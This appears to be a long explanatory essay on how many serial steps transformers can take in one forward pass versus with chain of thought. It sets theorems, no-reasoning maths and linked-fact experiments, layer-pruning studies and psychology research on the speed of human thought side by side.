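Longer chains keep adding power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, write $\mathrm{CoT}(r)$ for the problems that a transformer can solve with a chain whose length is proportional to $r(n)$. They prove that for any reasonable $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

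$$\mathrm{CoT}(r) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r^{1+\varepsilon})$$

so some problems are out of reach with $n^2$ tokens but not with $n^{2.1}$. Unlike the argument about the cups, this needs no unproven assumption. It builds on a theorem from the 1960s that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the two chains would have one million and about two million tokens. But the theorem ignores constant factors, so it doesn't guarantee that the second million would help at this particular length.

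### A limit that needs no assumption

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first proof that doesn't depend on an open question for ordinary language models with several layers. Their task is to look things up in a series of tables, where each look-up uses the previous answer and a new item from a list of queries:

$$i_1 = f_1(w_1), \quad i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L-1})$$

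This is hard because the table for the last look-up comes first in the text and the queries $w$ come at the end. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the tokens in the tables can't attend to the queries, and the model can't merge the tables in advance. If tokens could attend in both directions, the model could merge the tables, and a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ would be enough.

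A model with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads of size $d$ and numbers of $p$ bits can't solve the task with $L$ look-ups if

$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is the length of the text. The left-hand side measures how much information a token can collect through attention in one layer. GPT-3 has 96 heads of size 128, and with 16-bit numbers this gives $96 \times 128 \times 16 = 196{,}608$. Solving for $n$, we get

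$$n \ge 196{,}608^{\,16^L}$$

With one layer, the text would have to be about $5 \times 10^{84}$ tokens long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$). With two layers, it would have to be about $10^{1355}$ tokens long. With GPT-3's 96 layers, the number of tokens would have about $10^{116}$ digits.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, made the same calculation for two Qwen models with 28 and 64 layers, and got numbers with about $10^{34}$ and $10^{78}$ digits. So the theorem doesn't limit any real model in practice. It also doesn't show that GPT-3 can do 96 look-ups in one pass, because the true limit may be far lower than the one Chen and colleagues could prove.

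An earlier result for a single layer has a similar weakness. According to *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), it holds only when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. A layer of GPT-3 has about 1.8 billion parameters, but the text describing the functions can be at most 2,048 tokens long. *Indexing* (2026) lists proving such limits for transformers with several layers and unlimited precision as an open problem.

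Chen and colleagues do show that, for any fixed $L$, a model with $L$ layers has to keep getting larger to solve the task as texts grow, whereas a model with one more layer can solve it while staying very small. A model with a single layer can also stay small if it writes out the $L$ intermediate answers.

### When models need the chain

Two studies from August and September 2026 looked for these limits in trained models. Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, but by no more than 5 on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge.

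This shows where a chain helps, but it is weak evidence about serial depth. Kurtulush classes the maths problems as complete for P, but one of the two sets, GSM8K, has word problems of two to eight steps. A task with at most eight steps cannot be complete for P, because completeness concerns problems of unlimited size. The models have 28 to 64 layers, which should leave room for eight steps. An AI model that sorted the questions by the kind of computation they require also agreed poorly with Kurtulush's labels, scoring 0.29 against a target of 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

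He and colleagues used moves of five objects. For this task, theory predicts that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth circuit can do noticeably better than guessing among the 60 possible answers once the series is long enough. Small transformers that wrote out the arrangement after each move were right every time, up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

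One of their results doesn't follow from the theory. They trained some models to write only every second arrangement, or fewer, so each written step covered two or more moves, and all of these models did no better than chance. But their four-layer models could follow about 30 moves without any chain, so two moves per step can't have been too many for the layers. Training again seems the more likely cause.

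The larger models they tested also failed, on sequences far too short for depth to be the reason. They described the moves in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain, the largest model got 62% right for four moves and 29% for eight. With filler instead, no model scored above 3% even for four moves. The models did equally badly on a version equivalent to adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 60, which a fixed-depth circuit can do at any length. These models clearly needed the chain, but not because tracking five objects is beyond TC0.

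On competition maths, removing the chain of thought lowered open reasoning models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences had little effect, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered scores as much as removing it. He et al. prove that once the chain is complete, the answer must be computable in one more forward pass. This is consistent with the result for shuffled sentences, since a model can still find the sentence that states the answer.

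### A finite model and half a second of brain time

Theorems about growing inputs imply very little about any single length. For any fixed number of swaps, a lookup table gives the right answer at small depth. Five cups allow ten different swaps, so a table covering every sequence of 20 swaps would need $10^{20}$ entries. The definition of TC0 still allows such a table, because its size limit applies only to growth with input length.

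For a finite model, the rates of growth are more informative. Each time the series doubles in length, the model needs a few more layers, twice as many written tokens, or a much greater width. A designer can use these rates to judge which change will help most with a longer series. We can't use them to find where GPT-3 fails, and the constructions suggest that, with suitable weights, it would have more layers than it needs for any series that fits in its context window.

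The same reasoning applies to a brain that has only half a second. Its 50 to 100 processing stages are a fixed depth, even with feedback, because we can unroll the loops into a longer stack. If we could keep adding neurons without adding time, and if each stage did no more than a few layers of majority gates could, the brain would also be in TC0 and would face the same conditional limit on tracking five cups as a forward pass.

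That limit matters even less for a brain than for GPT-3. If merging two moves took five stages of 10 milliseconds each, ten rounds would take half a second, which is enough for 1,024 swaps. But a person shown all the swaps on a page still couldn't work out the result that fast, because nobody can read that much at a glance and the first round would need 512 groups of neurons, each ready to merge a different pair.

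However, people normally watch the swaps happen, so the brain can update its picture of the row after each one, using the same neurons every time, much as an RNN does. At one swap per second, 1,024 swaps take 17 minutes, long enough for about 100,000 consecutive stages. A transformer that reads the same swaps as text has the same number of layers for all 1,024 as for one, unless it generates text, which lets it run through its layers again for each new token.

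## Maths problems and linked facts answered without written reasoning

The constructions for following cups show what a forward pass could do with the right weights. Researchers test what trained models actually do by asking them questions and making them answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems without written reasoning. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school pupils, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school competitions. His prompt gave ten example problems with only their answers and asked for only a number. For Anthropic's Claude models, he also wrote "Answer:" at the start of the reply so that the model couldn't write out any reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, or 51% when the prompt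 repeated the problem five times. With written reasoning, it got 91%.

Greenblatt avoided better-known problem sets because Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90% of their problems without written reasoning and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which suggests it had memorised the answers. On his own set, its success rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

With each problem repeated, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those estimated to take a person 3 to 4 minutes. Among these, it correctly found the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. It gave the wrong number of three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

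The human times are the weakest part of the experiment because nobody timed any humans. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. If it gave some problems short times because they were easy for the model, its success will track the estimates better than it would track real times. The estimates could also all be too low or too high. They are more reliable for comparing models with each other, since the same estimates are used for every model.

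### Turning scores into minutes

Researchers often summarise such results as a time horizon, the human time at which a model solves half of the problems. To find it, they fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^a}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of solving a problem that takes a person time $t$. The horizon $h$ is the time at which this chance is one half, and $a$ determines how quickly the chance falls as $t$ increases.

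In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026), researchers fitted this kind of curve to 31 tests with short answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under one minute to about an hour. The fit gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, but Astra had scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, which left little evidence of where it starts to fail. When the researchers added ten imaginary tests with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, its horizon dropped to 18.7 minutes. Their rough guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

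A commenter asked what justified the imaginary zeros, a fair objection because the result depends heavily on them. The competition maths test gives a more reliable figure because it needs no imaginary problems. Astra solved 77% of its 897 problems, which apparently come from Greenblatt's set, and GPT-5.5 solved 39%. On this test alone, Astra's horizon is about 15 minutes by the best fit, or 24 minutes by the median of repeated fits to resampled data.

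On KenKen, a number puzzle, the corresponding median is 15 seconds. A single horizon per model hides differences like this. The success rate also falls gradually as problems take people longer. With $h = 18.7$ minutes and the fitted $a = 0.55$, Astra would solve 80% of problems that take a person 1.5 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours.

Astra is also a looped transformer, so its scores don't cleanly measure what a model can do when each layer runs only once.

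### Why human minutes don't measure serial steps

In three and a half minutes, a brain has time for 21,000 to 42,000 processing stages of 5 to 10 milliseconds each. A forward pass of GPT-3 has 576 long sums in series. Anthropic doesn't publish the depth of Opus 4.5, but even a model several times as deep as GPT-3 would have far fewer than 21,000. If Opus 4.5 needed as many serial steps as a person, it couldn't solve these problems in one pass.

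A model answering without written reasoning doesn't have to reproduce all of a person's steps, because most of them aren't part of the shortest solution. The octopus problem asks how many ways eight tentacles can be paired. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the one after that has three. The last two have to go together, so the answer is $7 \times 5 \times 3 = 105$, which takes two multiplications in a row. A student spends most of the time reading, picturing the tentacles, looking for a method and checking the result, and even a simple mental operation takes many neural stages. A model that has seen many pairing problems in training may recognise the pattern straight away.

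The palindrome problem also needs few serial steps. For each first digit from 1 to 9, at most one middle digit gives a multiple of 11, so nine checks could run in parallel before a final count. Opus 4.5 still got it wrong, but a model may fail a problem for reasons unrelated to serial depth. The time people take to solve a problem is a reasonable measure of how hard it is for them, but we can't convert that time into serial depth.

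### Counting to 300 before answering

Greenblatt also tried putting meaningless text between the problem and the answer. When the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%, solving about 53 more problems. A row of dots gave 50%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text gave 51%.

These filler tokens are in the prompt from the start, so they give the model more computation but no more serial depth. In a model with 96 layers, 300 of them would add 28,800 states, but the longest path would still be 96 layers.

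The extra states can hold intermediate results. Suppose the problem is

$$(12 \times 7) + (15 \times 9) + (8 \times 13)$$

The model could work out each product at a different filler token, all in the same layers, and add them up in later layers. Without filler, it has to fit all this work into the states of the few tokens at the end of the prompt.

Repeating the problem helps about as much. It may have the further advantage that the model can draw on the whole problem at every word of the second copy, whereas it processes most of the first copy before reaching the question.

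Extra space for intermediate results can help even with tasks that look serial. For instance, a model that combines cup swaps in pairs has to store the combined results somewhere. Greenblatt notes that filler can't overcome the limit set by the number of layers, but it can let a model use those layers better.

Nobody has shown what Opus 4.5 does with the filler. With a count to 100 as filler, its score on pure arithmetic rose from 47% to 59%, a larger gain than on the competition problems. Those problems also contain a lot of arithmetic, so better arithmetic might explain the whole effect.

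GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no measurable gain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved on the competition problems, but its arithmetic score, 53% at baseline, fell to 32% with filler and rose to 68% when the problem was repeated. GPT-6 Astra gained about 12 percentage points on competition maths with a count to 500 as filler, more than Opus 4.5 did.

A commenter suggested a different explanation. Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, and language models are sensitive to wording. Perhaps the model just took this as a sign that a correct answer mattered. Greenblatt tested the idea by changing the wording and the filler separately:

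| Prompt for Opus 4.5 | Correct |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| A promise of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |

The score depends on whether the filler is present and hardly at all on the description. For Opus 4.5, this is good evidence against the commenter's explanation. The model may be dividing a problem among the extra tokens or, as another commenter proposed, making several attempts at the whole problem. Both would be parallel work, and this result doesn't distinguish between them.

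### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Answering a question that links two facts takes two steps in series. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

Suppose a lower layer adds "Texas" to the state of the token "Dallas". Attention can then carry this to the end of the question, where a later layer has to supply "Austin". The order matters because each layer has its own weights. If the model stores state capitals only in layer 20 and "Texas" first appears in layer 30, the model stores both facts but can't link them in one pass. It would need a second copy of the capitals in a later layer. If the model writes "Texas" before answering, the word goes back in at the first layer, so layer 20 can use it.

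*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites Anthropic's *On the biology of a large language model* (2025) among the studies that found complex mechanisms spanning several layers.

A correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model reasoned in two steps, since Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the United States because her name often appears near the country's in its training data. The researchers therefore excluded questions where the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in training.

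Researchers can also rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), they trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, then asked questions that linked them. The models failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with a real one.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions from real facts in unlikely combinations. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year you get by adding 1900 to the atomic number of technetium. A question with three facts might then ask for a winner's birthday. He designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

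| Model | Two linked facts | Three linked facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four linked facts, every model Greenblatt tested performed at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. He counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

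The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that included a count to 300. Without the count, Gemini got 46% and 18%. The extra tokens allow more parallel work, which helps a lot even though the facts must be looked up in sequence. They may let the model finish the first look-up in a lower layer, which leaves more layers for the next.

Two models Greenblatt tested did much worse when a question required one more serial step. When he asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as one person's age at death and the number of plays another wrote, Opus 4.5 got 86% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. A model can look up both numbers in parallel. When he asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, Opus 4.5 dropped to 7% and Gemini to 36%, although the periodic table is well known. A model can't look up the element until it has the sum, and by then the computation may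 have passed the layers that store the elements.

Opus 4.5 did much better when it didn't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them along with the question. The model then linked two or three facts perfectly, and linked four correctly more than 75% of the time. It therefore has enough layers for four look-ups, and its trouble with recalled facts must come at least partly from where and how it stores them. GPT-6 Astra made no errors on a similar task with up to ten look-ups, where GPT-5.5 scored 63%. But such tasks may need fewer serial steps than look-ups, because a model with all the tables in its prompt can merge them in pairs.

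### What happens in the upper half of the stack

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use later layers to build on the results of earlier ones. Most of their tests used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers, and ten problems from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what the other layers did.

Skipping a layer in the lower half changed the work of many later layers. Skipping one in the upper half changed the next token's probabilities but had little effect on the layers above. When layers were skipped only for the earlier tokens of a text, the upper half barely mattered for the later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The upper half seems to refine the choice of the next token without producing much that later tokens can use.

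Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models make more use of high layers for questions with more linked facts or for harder maths problems. Problems with more steps should make more use of those layers if models solve them one step after another inside a pass.

They also compared two separately trained Qwen 2.5 models, with 28 and 48 layers, by using a simple linear formula to predict the states in one from the states in the other. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each stack. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers, in smaller steps.

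Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, with 28 to 64 layers. They looked for the "effective depth" at which a model stops working out new features and starts refining its answer. In one measure, this is the layer where changes switch from cancelling parts of a token's state to strengthening what is already there. In the other two, they converted each layer's state directly into a prediction and noted when it came close to the final one. For the instruction-tuned model with 64 layers, they got these depths:

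| Measure | Everyday language | School maths | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes start to strengthen the state | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| Gap to the final probabilities falls below half its maximum | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Top five tokens start to overlap with the final five | 61 | 60 | 60 |

Harder problems didn't lead to greater depth on any of the measures. Training on long chains of thought didn't increase depth either, so models trained this way probably reason better because of the text they write.

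However, the measures differ on how much of the stack the model uses. One puts the change about two-thirds of the way up, and the others put it near the top. Hu and colleagues admit that their measures are somewhat unstable. For a small reasoning model with 28 layers, the measure based on probabilities gave a depth of 20 on everyday language, 1 on school maths and 24 on AIME problems. We therefore shouldn't conclude from these studies that a particular share of the layers is wasted.

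The lack of any increase with difficulty is more convincing, but it has other possible explanations. Harder maths problems often have longer written solutions, and each token of those solutions may take no more computation than a token of the solution to an easy problem. A model could also link two or three facts entirely in its lower half. Forty layers are more than enough for that, and a measure of how much the model uses its upper layers would not detect it.

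Whether a transformer uses later layers for later steps of a calculation may depend more on its training than on its architecture. Small transformers did this when Csordás and colleagues trained them from scratch on maths problems, but fine-tuning Llama mostly failed to produce the effect. An ordinary transformer can evidently learn to do this, but learning to predict general text may not teach it to.

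### Taking layers out

If the upper layers do little, a model should perform almost as well without some of them. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and others removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the model got worse at maths.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models, either the last ones or those that changed a token's state the least, and retrained the shortened models on answers written by the originals. After this, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required writing out a solution or other text.

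Retraining on the same kind of problem recovered only part of the accuracy lost by removing layers. On GSM8K, Llama scored 79% with all its layers, 1% with a quarter of them removed, and at best 52% after full retraining on GSM8K problems. The corresponding scores for Qwen 2.5 7B were 89%, 2% and 65%.

These scores depend both on what the model computes in a single pass and on how well it writes a long text, where one mistake can make later steps wrong. Shrestha and colleagues therefore also tested 200 short calculations, such as $(7 + 5) - 6$, and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered its accuracy, which shows that the removal damages arithmetic even within one pass.

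That is evidence that the middle layers do useful work, but it doesn't show that the calculation needs all 32 of Llama's layers in sequence. The missing layer may have held a skill that no other layer had, and a model trained with fewer layers might have learned that skill in another layer.

### Can a model build on a new idea?

Some people argue that transformers can't invent much because they have a limited number of layers. A new gadget might depend on 500 insights, many of which make sense only after the earlier ones. If a model with 96 layers needs 30 of them to work out an insight that wasn't in its training data, it has 66 left to build on that insight, and computation for the next token starts again at the first layer. On this view, a model can make real progress only if further training puts each insight into its weights.

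The argument is largely right for ideas that the model doesn't write down. Later tokens can use the first insight only from layer 31 upwards. A second insight of the same size would be ready at layer 60 and a third at layer 90, so the model can build only three such insights on one another, however many tokens the text has. It may not manage even three if little from the upper half of the layers reaches later tokens, as Csordás and colleagues found in Llama.

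The figure of 30 layers is only a guess, though, and the argument is much weaker once the model can write. The model can read a written insight back in at the first layer, and understanding a sentence may take far fewer layers than coming up with it, just as people find it easier to follow a proof than to discover one. The number of layers then limits the size of each step between written results, but not the number of steps, as long as the model can express its ideas in words and they fit in its context window.

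Putting insights into the weights may also help less than the argument assumes. GPT-4o couldn't link two made-up facts in one pass after learning both in training, while Opus 4.5 could link several facts from tables in its prompt. The models and tasks differed, and a fact in a table is much simpler than an insight, but the results suggest that a model can sometimes build on something new more easily when it is in the text than when it is in the weights.

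## Scanning memory and mental arithmetic: human thought over several seconds

A person doing a sum also needs intermediate results, but can keep them in mind without writing them down. Psychologists can't observe these results directly, so they measure how much more time people take when a task is longer or a second task interferes.

### Searching a short list in memory

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, timed people as they checked a digit against a list they had just memorised. They saw one to six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared, and they pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it hadn't. The eight people whose results he analysed chose the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so they had nearly always remembered the list correctly.

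The average response time in milliseconds rose in an almost straight line with the number of digits $n$:

$$t \approx 397 + 38n$$

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, spending 38 milliseconds on each. The other 397 milliseconds cover steps that don't depend on the list's length, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand.

People also seemed to search the whole list even after finding a match. If they had stopped at the match, a list of six would have taken 3.5 comparisons on average, and the line for "yes" answers would have been half as steep as the line for "no" answers. But for lists of two to six digits, the two lines were about equally steep. Sternberg suggested that checking for a match might be slow, in which case it would be quicker to finish the search and check once at the end.

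In a second experiment, people used the same list for many trials in a row and still took 38 milliseconds per digit. Later studies found similar speeds. *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures*, an analysis of many such studies, gives an average of 37 milliseconds per item.

If each neural stage takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, one comparison would take about four to eight stages, and a search through six digits would take about 23 to 46. A transformer doesn't need more layers for a longer list, because attention can compare the test digit with every digit in the list at once.

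### Parallel searches that look serial

Sternberg ruled out two ways the brain might compare all the digits at once. If every comparison took the same fixed time, a longer list would take no longer, but it did. A longer list would take longer if comparison times varied independently, because the search would finish only when the slowest comparison did. But the measured increase was larger than the maximum he calculated for this case.

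James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, replied in the early 1970s that comparisons might affect one another by sharing a limited capacity. Suppose three comparisons run at once, each at a third of full speed, and their times follow an exponential distribution. Each would take 114 milliseconds on average at that speed, but the first to finish would take only 38 on average. The other two then share the freed capacity, so the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds on average, and the last 38 milliseconds after that.

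| Digits in the list | One at a time | In parallel, independent | In parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 57 ms | 76 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 79 ms | 152 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 93 ms | 228 ms |

If the times are exponentially distributed, the first and last columns match in their whole distributions as well as their averages, so more trials of the same kind couldn't tell them apart. The straight line therefore shows how much time each extra digit adds, but not whether the brain processes the digits one at a time.

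Other experiments can distinguish some of these models. *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* describes a design in which people remember two items, and the researcher makes each comparison fast or slow by changing how similar the item is to the test item. Suppose a fast comparison takes 40 milliseconds and a slow one takes 60. In a serial search, slowing one comparison adds 20 milliseconds and slowing both adds 40. In a parallel search with independent comparisons, slowing both adds only 20 because the delays overlap.

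The dispute has lasted for decades. Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and still considered a serial search of the whole list the best explanation, according to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*.

### Two tasks at once

Stronger evidence for a serial limit comes from giving people two simple tasks in quick succession. They respond late to the second, even when one task uses the eyes and the other the ears. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, can reach half a second or more, which *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* equates to about 7 extra metres of braking distance at 30 miles per hour.

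Harold Pashler's explanation is that people can perceive two things at once and carry out two movements at once, but can choose only one response at a time. Call the durations of perception, choice and movement $P$, $C$ and $M$, and let the second task start $\Delta$ after the first. The second response then comes at

$$t_2 = \max(P_1 + C_1,\; \Delta + P_2) + C_2 + M_2$$

after the start of the first task. If the second task starts late enough, the choice for the first is already over and there is no delay.

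Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, tested this model by making one task harder in three ways. People judged whether a number on a screen was larger or smaller than 45, and whether a tone was high or low. The table shows how much each change slowed them when the number came first and the tone followed within 350 milliseconds:

| Change to the number task | Delay to the number response | Delay to the tone response |
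|---|---|---|
| Number spelled out as a word | 74 ms | 87 ms |
| Number close to 45 | 91 ms | 100 ms |
| Two taps instead of one | 175 ms | No significant delay |

The extra tap didn't delay the tone task, so movement isn't part of the bottleneck. Reversing the order of the tasks separated the other two stages, reading the number and comparing it with 45. When the number came shortly after the tone, spelling it out no longer made a significant difference, because people could read the word while they waited. A number close to 45 still slowed them by 86 milliseconds, so the comparison couldn't start until the wait was over.

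For the easiest version of the number task, Sigman and Dehaene estimated 550 milliseconds for this central stage and 180 milliseconds for perception and movement together. People answered whichever task came first about 150 milliseconds more slowly than the model predicts, so some of the 550 milliseconds may be spent organising the two tasks. In *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (2006), the same researchers found evidence that people actively organise the tasks when they don't know which will come first.

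A central stage of 550 milliseconds is long enough for 55 to 110 successive neural stages, at 5 to 10 milliseconds each. The experiment shows that a second decision has to wait for the first, but not how many of those neural stages a single decision needs.

### Slow steps made of fast ones

In *The human Turing machine*, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) proposed an explanation of how a brain with billions of neurons working in parallel could produce such a slow, serial process. They borrowed the idea of a production, a rule that carries out an action when a condition holds. Someone adding a column of digits might have one production for carrying a 1 and another for moving to the next column.

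In this account, many productions compete at once. Groups of neurons accumulate evidence for each production from the senses and memory, and inhibit the other groups. When one group reaches a threshold, its production is carried out and changes what the person is attending to or remembering. The competition then starts again from this new state. Each round takes 100 to 250 milliseconds, enough time for 10 to 25 neural stages of 10 milliseconds each.

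Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this. The monkeys traced a curve to a coloured marker, then looked for a disc of the same colour. Neurons in V1 first responded to the display after 41 milliseconds. Their activity distinguished the curve at 192 milliseconds and the disc at 435 milliseconds. The search for the disc took 243 milliseconds and required the colour found by tracing the curve.

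The theory goes well beyond these recordings. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) simulated a sequence of two tasks with spiking neurons. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and Roelfsema, 2013) presented a network that could store a value such as $x = 5$ and do simplified arithmetic. These models show that such a mechanism could work, but not that the brain uses it.

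The steps also overlap somewhat. When people add 2 to a number and compare the result with 5, they seem to start comparing before they have finished adding. Steps of thought also vary widely in duration, from 38 milliseconds for each of Sternberg's comparisons to 550 milliseconds for the decision about 45, so they can't serve as a fixed unit.

### Ten bits per second

Another way to measure the speed of thought is by the rate at which information passes through a person. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates this rate at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist writes two words, or about ten characters, per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

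Tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it give similar figures. One champion memorised a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds. Specifying the order of 52 cards takes 226 bits, so the champion took in 17.7 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so roughly one bit in a hundred million affects what the person does.

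The estimate depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not count. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) reports about 39 bits per second when measured by sounds and 13 when measured by words. Zheng and Meister's own table goes up to 50 for recognising objects, so "tens of bits" would describe it about as well as "ten".

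Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, accepted the figure for conscious tasks. But he told The New York Times (2024) that it would be far higher if it included the unconscious control of standing and walking.

For counting serial steps, the bigger problem is that a long calculation can involve very little information. There are 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another, so a problem that multiplies two of them contains about 13 bits. Someone who solves it in ten seconds takes in 1.3 bits per second, and the answer adds no information because the question already determines it. We therefore can't infer from the rate how many steps the person needed. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person.

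### Multiplying 47 by 36

One way to do this sum in your head is to split both numbers into tens and units:

1. $40 \times 30 = 1{,}200$
2. $7 \times 30 = 210$
3. $1{,}200 + 210 = 1{,}410$
4. $40 \times 6 = 240$
5. $7 \times 6 = 42$
6. $240 + 42 = 282$
7. $1{,}410 + 282 = 1{,}692$

Suppose this takes ten seconds. How many steps that makes depends on the unit:

| Unit | Number in ten seconds | Time for each |
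|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operation | 7 | 1.4 seconds |
| Round of competing productions | 40–100 | 100–250 ms |
| Neural processing stage | 1,000 | 10 ms |

Each operation lasts long enough for about 143 neural stages, or 6 to 14 rounds of competition. A person has to recall a product, keep earlier results in mind and decide what to do next, so it isn't surprising that an operation takes more than one round.

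The calculation needs only three operations in series, since all four products could be worked out at once, then the two smaller additions, then the last one. People do all seven operations one by one because of the way they calculate. Some of the 1,000 stages may not contribute to the answer, since part of the time may go into repeating 1,410 to remember it.

A model can write the same seven lines as a chain of thought. If they take 60 tokens, a model with 96 layers runs 60 forward passes, or 5,760 layers in sequence. Many of these passes contribute little to the sum because they only produce an equals sign or copy a digit. The person and the model both carry out a long calculation by repeating a short process, and in both cases counting the repetitions overestimates how much serial work the sum needs.

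### What the next step starts from

A brain starts each step with its neurons in the state the last step left them. A person multiplying 47 by 36 may still have $47 \times 30 = 1{,}410$ in mind while working out $47 \times 6$, along with a rough sense that the final answer will be near 1,700. Any of this activity can influence the next step, whether or not the person puts it into words. In the monkeys, the colour found in the first step affected V1 during the second.

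A standard transformer feeds only the chosen token back into its first layer. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries at most 16 bits. The model can also reread the much richer states it stored for earlier tokens, but rereading doesn't process them any further, so the lower layers can't use an estimate of 1,700 that the model never writes down. Some newer models avoid this restriction by carrying their internal states forward.

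The contrast is less sharp if Zylberberg and colleagues are right about the brain. In their theory, one production wins each round, much as a forward pass ends with one token. They think this helps a long calculation because turning noisy activity into a definite result stops small errors from building up. But losing productions can leave some activity behind, which affects the next round at every level it reaches.

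The transformer has an advantage in memory. A person can forget 1,410 while working out 282 and have to start again. Once a model has written 1,410, the exact number stays available while it remains in the context window, although the model may still copy it wrongly.

### Is chain of thought like inner speech?

People often talk themselves through a sum silently, much as a model writes a chain of thought. In both, words come one at a time and keep earlier results available for later steps. Sternberg's participants reported repeating the digits to themselves, but they searched their memory about four times as fast as people can silently say digits. He concluded that the silent speech only kept the list in memory, while a separate, faster process searched it. Similarly, in a chain of thought, the written tokens preserve results and the forward passes do the calculating.

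Inner speech, like a chain of thought, also leaves out most of the computation. Zylberberg and colleagues note that people can't observe what happens within a single step, and that in two-task experiments they don't notice how slow their second response is.

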